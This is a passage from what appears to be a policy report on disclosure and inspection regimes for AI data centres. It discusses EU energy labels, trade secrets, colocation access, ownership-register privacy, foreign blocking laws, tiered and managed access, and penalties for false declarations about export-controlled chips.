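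Campaigners have also objected to the EU's new rating label, which the Commission published in September as *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). Parliament and the Council had two months to examine it, according to Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme*. WeMove Europe's *Write to MEPs* (2026) urged supporters to demand an objection by 9 November. Lighthouse Reports complains that the label gives efficiency ratios but not a site's total consumption.

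Publishing both a site's total energy use and its ratio of total energy to IT energy would help anyone estimating its computing capacity, because it would remove much of the uncertainty about cooling that makes electricity records hard to interpret. For example, if a 10,000-chip site used 105 gigawatt-hours in a year and its ratio was 1.36, its computers would have used about 77 gigawatt-hours.

National governments may not have to wait for the committee. EUDCA, the European data-centre trade association, finds the regulation hard to reconcile with the underlying directive, which requires member states to make operators publish site-level data. It concludes that each country's law determines what becomes public.

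### Non-disclosure agreements and tenants' cages

A non-disclosure agreement can't cancel a legal duty to report, and most agreements allow any disclosure that the law requires. These agreements do more harm in local planning, where there may be no such duty. US states have begun to push back against their use there, according to Tom's Guide's *States are starting to ban the secrecy behind AI data centers*.

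Officials can also go to court to protect a company's secrets. In 2021 The Dalles, a city in Oregon, sued the *Oregonian* newspaper to avoid releasing figures on Google's water use, which the city called a trade secret. The city settled in December 2022 and released the figures, which showed that Google's data centres used more than a quarter of its water. Because the case was settled, it set no precedent.

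In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields anyone from liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation. A technician could therefore give a list of missing serial numbers to BIS but could not safely give it to a newspaper.

Colocation contracts are a bigger obstacle to inspections. The tenant's machines typically stand in a locked cage, which the landlord may enter only for emergencies or agreed maintenance, so the landlord may not know which chips are inside. DIGITALEUROPE warned in 2024 that some types of data centre might not have ready access to the data the EU wanted.

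A landlord's consent may not be enough to let inspectors into a tenant's locked cage. In *Chapman v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled that police could not search a rented house just because the landlord had agreed. That case was about a home, but a data centre tenant would have a similar argument. An authority should send separate demands to the landlord and the tenant. At Lake Mariner, for example, it could ask TeraWulf for power readings and entry logs, and Fluidstack for the chips' serial numbers.

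A legislature could make official inspections easier by requiring every new colocation contract to allow them. It would also have to override conflicting clauses in existing contracts, since some leases on AI data centres last for many years.

### The 2022 ruling on ownership registers

Privacy law mainly protects the people who own or control the companies. On 22 November 2022, in a case from Luxembourg, the EU's Court of Justice closed beneficial-ownership registers to the general public. One applicant, known only as WM, argued that a public entry would expose their family to kidnapping and blackmail.

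The court accepted that fighting money laundering was a legitimate aim and that public registers could help. But it found the intrusion serious, because an unlimited number of people could learn about an owner's investments and keep the information. An earlier EU law had opened the registers only to people with a "legitimate interest". The Commission had found that term hard to define, but the court ruled that this difficulty did not justify opening the registers to everyone. It also said that journalists and campaign groups working against money laundering did have a legitimate interest.

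A data-centre regulator could still collect the names of beneficial owners and share them with other authorities. It could also publish the names of the landlord, operator and chip owner where these are companies. A public database of the individuals behind them would be much riskier in Europe, unless the regulator could show why each name had to be public. AI Now's proposal would face fewer problems if it made the same distinction between companies and individuals.

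### Foreign inspectors and blocking laws

An official has no right to inspect a site in another country without its government's consent, which is why BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police. However, under a policy it announced in October 2022, BIS can put a foreign company on its Unverified List if the company's government prevents a check for 60 days. This makes exports to the company harder. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List. A company facing these restrictions because of its government's decision has a strong reason to ask that government to change its mind.

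Several Chinese laws restrict cooperation with foreign authorities. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. Under rules from the same year, the commerce ministry can order companies not to comply with foreign laws that it considers unjustified. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law lets Chinese companies sue anyone who helps carry out discriminatory foreign measures against them. A Singaporean operator that dropped a Chinese tenant because it could not get a US licence might therefore face a lawsuit in China, which would matter mainly if the operator had assets there.

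Private investigators in China face risks too. In March 2023 Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that does corporate background checks, and detained five local employees. They later fined the firm about $1.5 million for unapproved investigations. An auditor tracing a data centre's owners into China would need local legal advice before interviewing anyone.

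Governments have resolved at least one comparable dispute. China had long refused to let American inspectors examine the work of Chinese auditors whose clients sold shares in New York. A 2020 US law put those clients at risk of being barred from American stock exchanges. In August 2022 the two governments reached an agreement, and American inspectors then spent nine weeks examining files in Hong Kong. In December they announced that they had been given complete access. China had a strong incentive to agree because its companies wanted American investors. The United States has less leverage over a site like Horinger, which Huawei appears to have filled with its own chips.

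European law causes fewer difficulties. The EU's blocking statute covers certain US sanctions on Cuba and Iran, but not US chip controls. Data-protection law could still prevent an operator from sending BIS the names of its staff or beneficial owners if its only legal basis is a US order. Serial numbers don't normally identify a person, so the operator could send those first.

When two countries' demands conflict, the operator can report to its own government, which then shares the data under an agreement. For example, Malaysia could collect inventories from sites in Johor and pass BIS the serial numbers it asked about. This would be slower than direct reporting, and BIS would have to trust Malaysia's checks.

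### Security risks from disclosure

Microsoft also gave the EU a security argument for secrecy. In the submission that Landmark Chambers quotes, it warned that attackers would be able to work out from a site's total bandwidth how much traffic they needed to overwhelm it. It added that electricity and traffic figures could help them identify strategically important sites, including discreet ones that hold government data.

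The security argument for confidentiality is persuasive for bandwidth and even more so for floor plans or cooling controls. It is weak for last year's electricity use or for the location of a very large site, which anyone can find in satellite images. Landmark Chambers notes that the Commission did not rely on the Aarhus Convention's security exception, which suggests that the Commission saw the confidentiality clause mainly as commercial protection.

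A regulator can keep sensitive details from the public while using them. But a database of every large site's chips and network links would attract foreign spies. The regulator could reduce the damage from a breach by leaving the most sensitive documents at the site, where inspectors could read them without taking copies.

### Tiered access

Under tiered access, different groups see different parts of a declaration. At the 10,000-chip site, the tiers might look like this:

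| Information | Who could see it | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the landlord, operator and chip owner | Public | None needed for most companies |
| Annual electricity use | Public | None, unless the site has a specific security case |
| Beneficial owners | Regulator, and others with a legitimate interest | Privacy |
| Chip models and numbers | Regulator | Trade secrets |
| Serial numbers | Regulator and export-control agencies | Trade secrets, and the risk of forged labels |
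| Rack map, floor plan and network links | Inspectors, at the site | Security |

Tiered access resolves most disputes about publication and costs little, but it doesn't reassure operators that distrust the regulator or give inspectors the right to enter a data centre.

### Managed access

Managed access protects secrets that inspectors might otherwise see during a visit. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country cover sensitive equipment, remove papers and log off computers before inspectors enter. The country can also ask them to choose a limited number of buildings at random to inspect. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns in another way.

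A data centre operator could turn off screens and cover customers' names on the racks. A closed cage is harder to inspect without revealing confidential information, and it could contain undeclared chips. Inspectors could accept a month of power readings instead of entering. If a bank's cage never drew more than 40 kilowatts, it could have run at most 57 H100s at their full 700 watts each, or 22 Rubin GPUs with a combined TPP of about 3 million, a quarter of the US remote-access threshold. Inspectors could reasonably leave that cage closed, but they should insist on entering one that drew 400 kilowatts. They would still need to check the meter, and power readings would not reveal chips that were switched off.

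### Private auditors and licence conditions

Independent auditors can promise confidentiality by contract, and an operator may prefer them to government officials. The constitutional limits still apply if the government forces operators to admit these auditors. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the US Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests by private railways because federal rules had encouraged the testing. As with checks on chip location, the operator should not be able to choose the auditor.

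Licence conditions are probably the best basis for inspections abroad. The 2024 US programme gave operators easier access to chips if they agreed in advance to on-site reviews, and the Supreme Court made clear in the hotel case that an owner can consent to a search. The *Monsanto* ruling suggests a similar bargain can work for trade secrets. But the foreign government still has to admit US officials, and an operator that already has all the chips it wants, or buys them from Huawei, has little reason to accept the conditions.

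### Penalties for false declarations

A government can penalise operators that would never consent to an inspection, provided that it can reach them or their assets. Someone who knowingly makes a false statement to a US agency can go to prison for up to five years, and a criminal violation of export controls can bring up to 20 years. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also impose civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction.

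Even large fines may not deter an operator that expects not to be caught. If an operator secretly sold 4,000 H100s abroad, at the price of $30,000 each that Baker and colleagues assume, the maximum fine would be $240 million. With a one-in-five chance of discovery, the expected fine would be $48 million, less than the $60 million the operator would gain if smugglers paid 50% above the normal price. An inspection programme that raised the chance of discovery to one in three would increase the expected fine to $80 million, which exceeds that gain even without counting the risk of prison.
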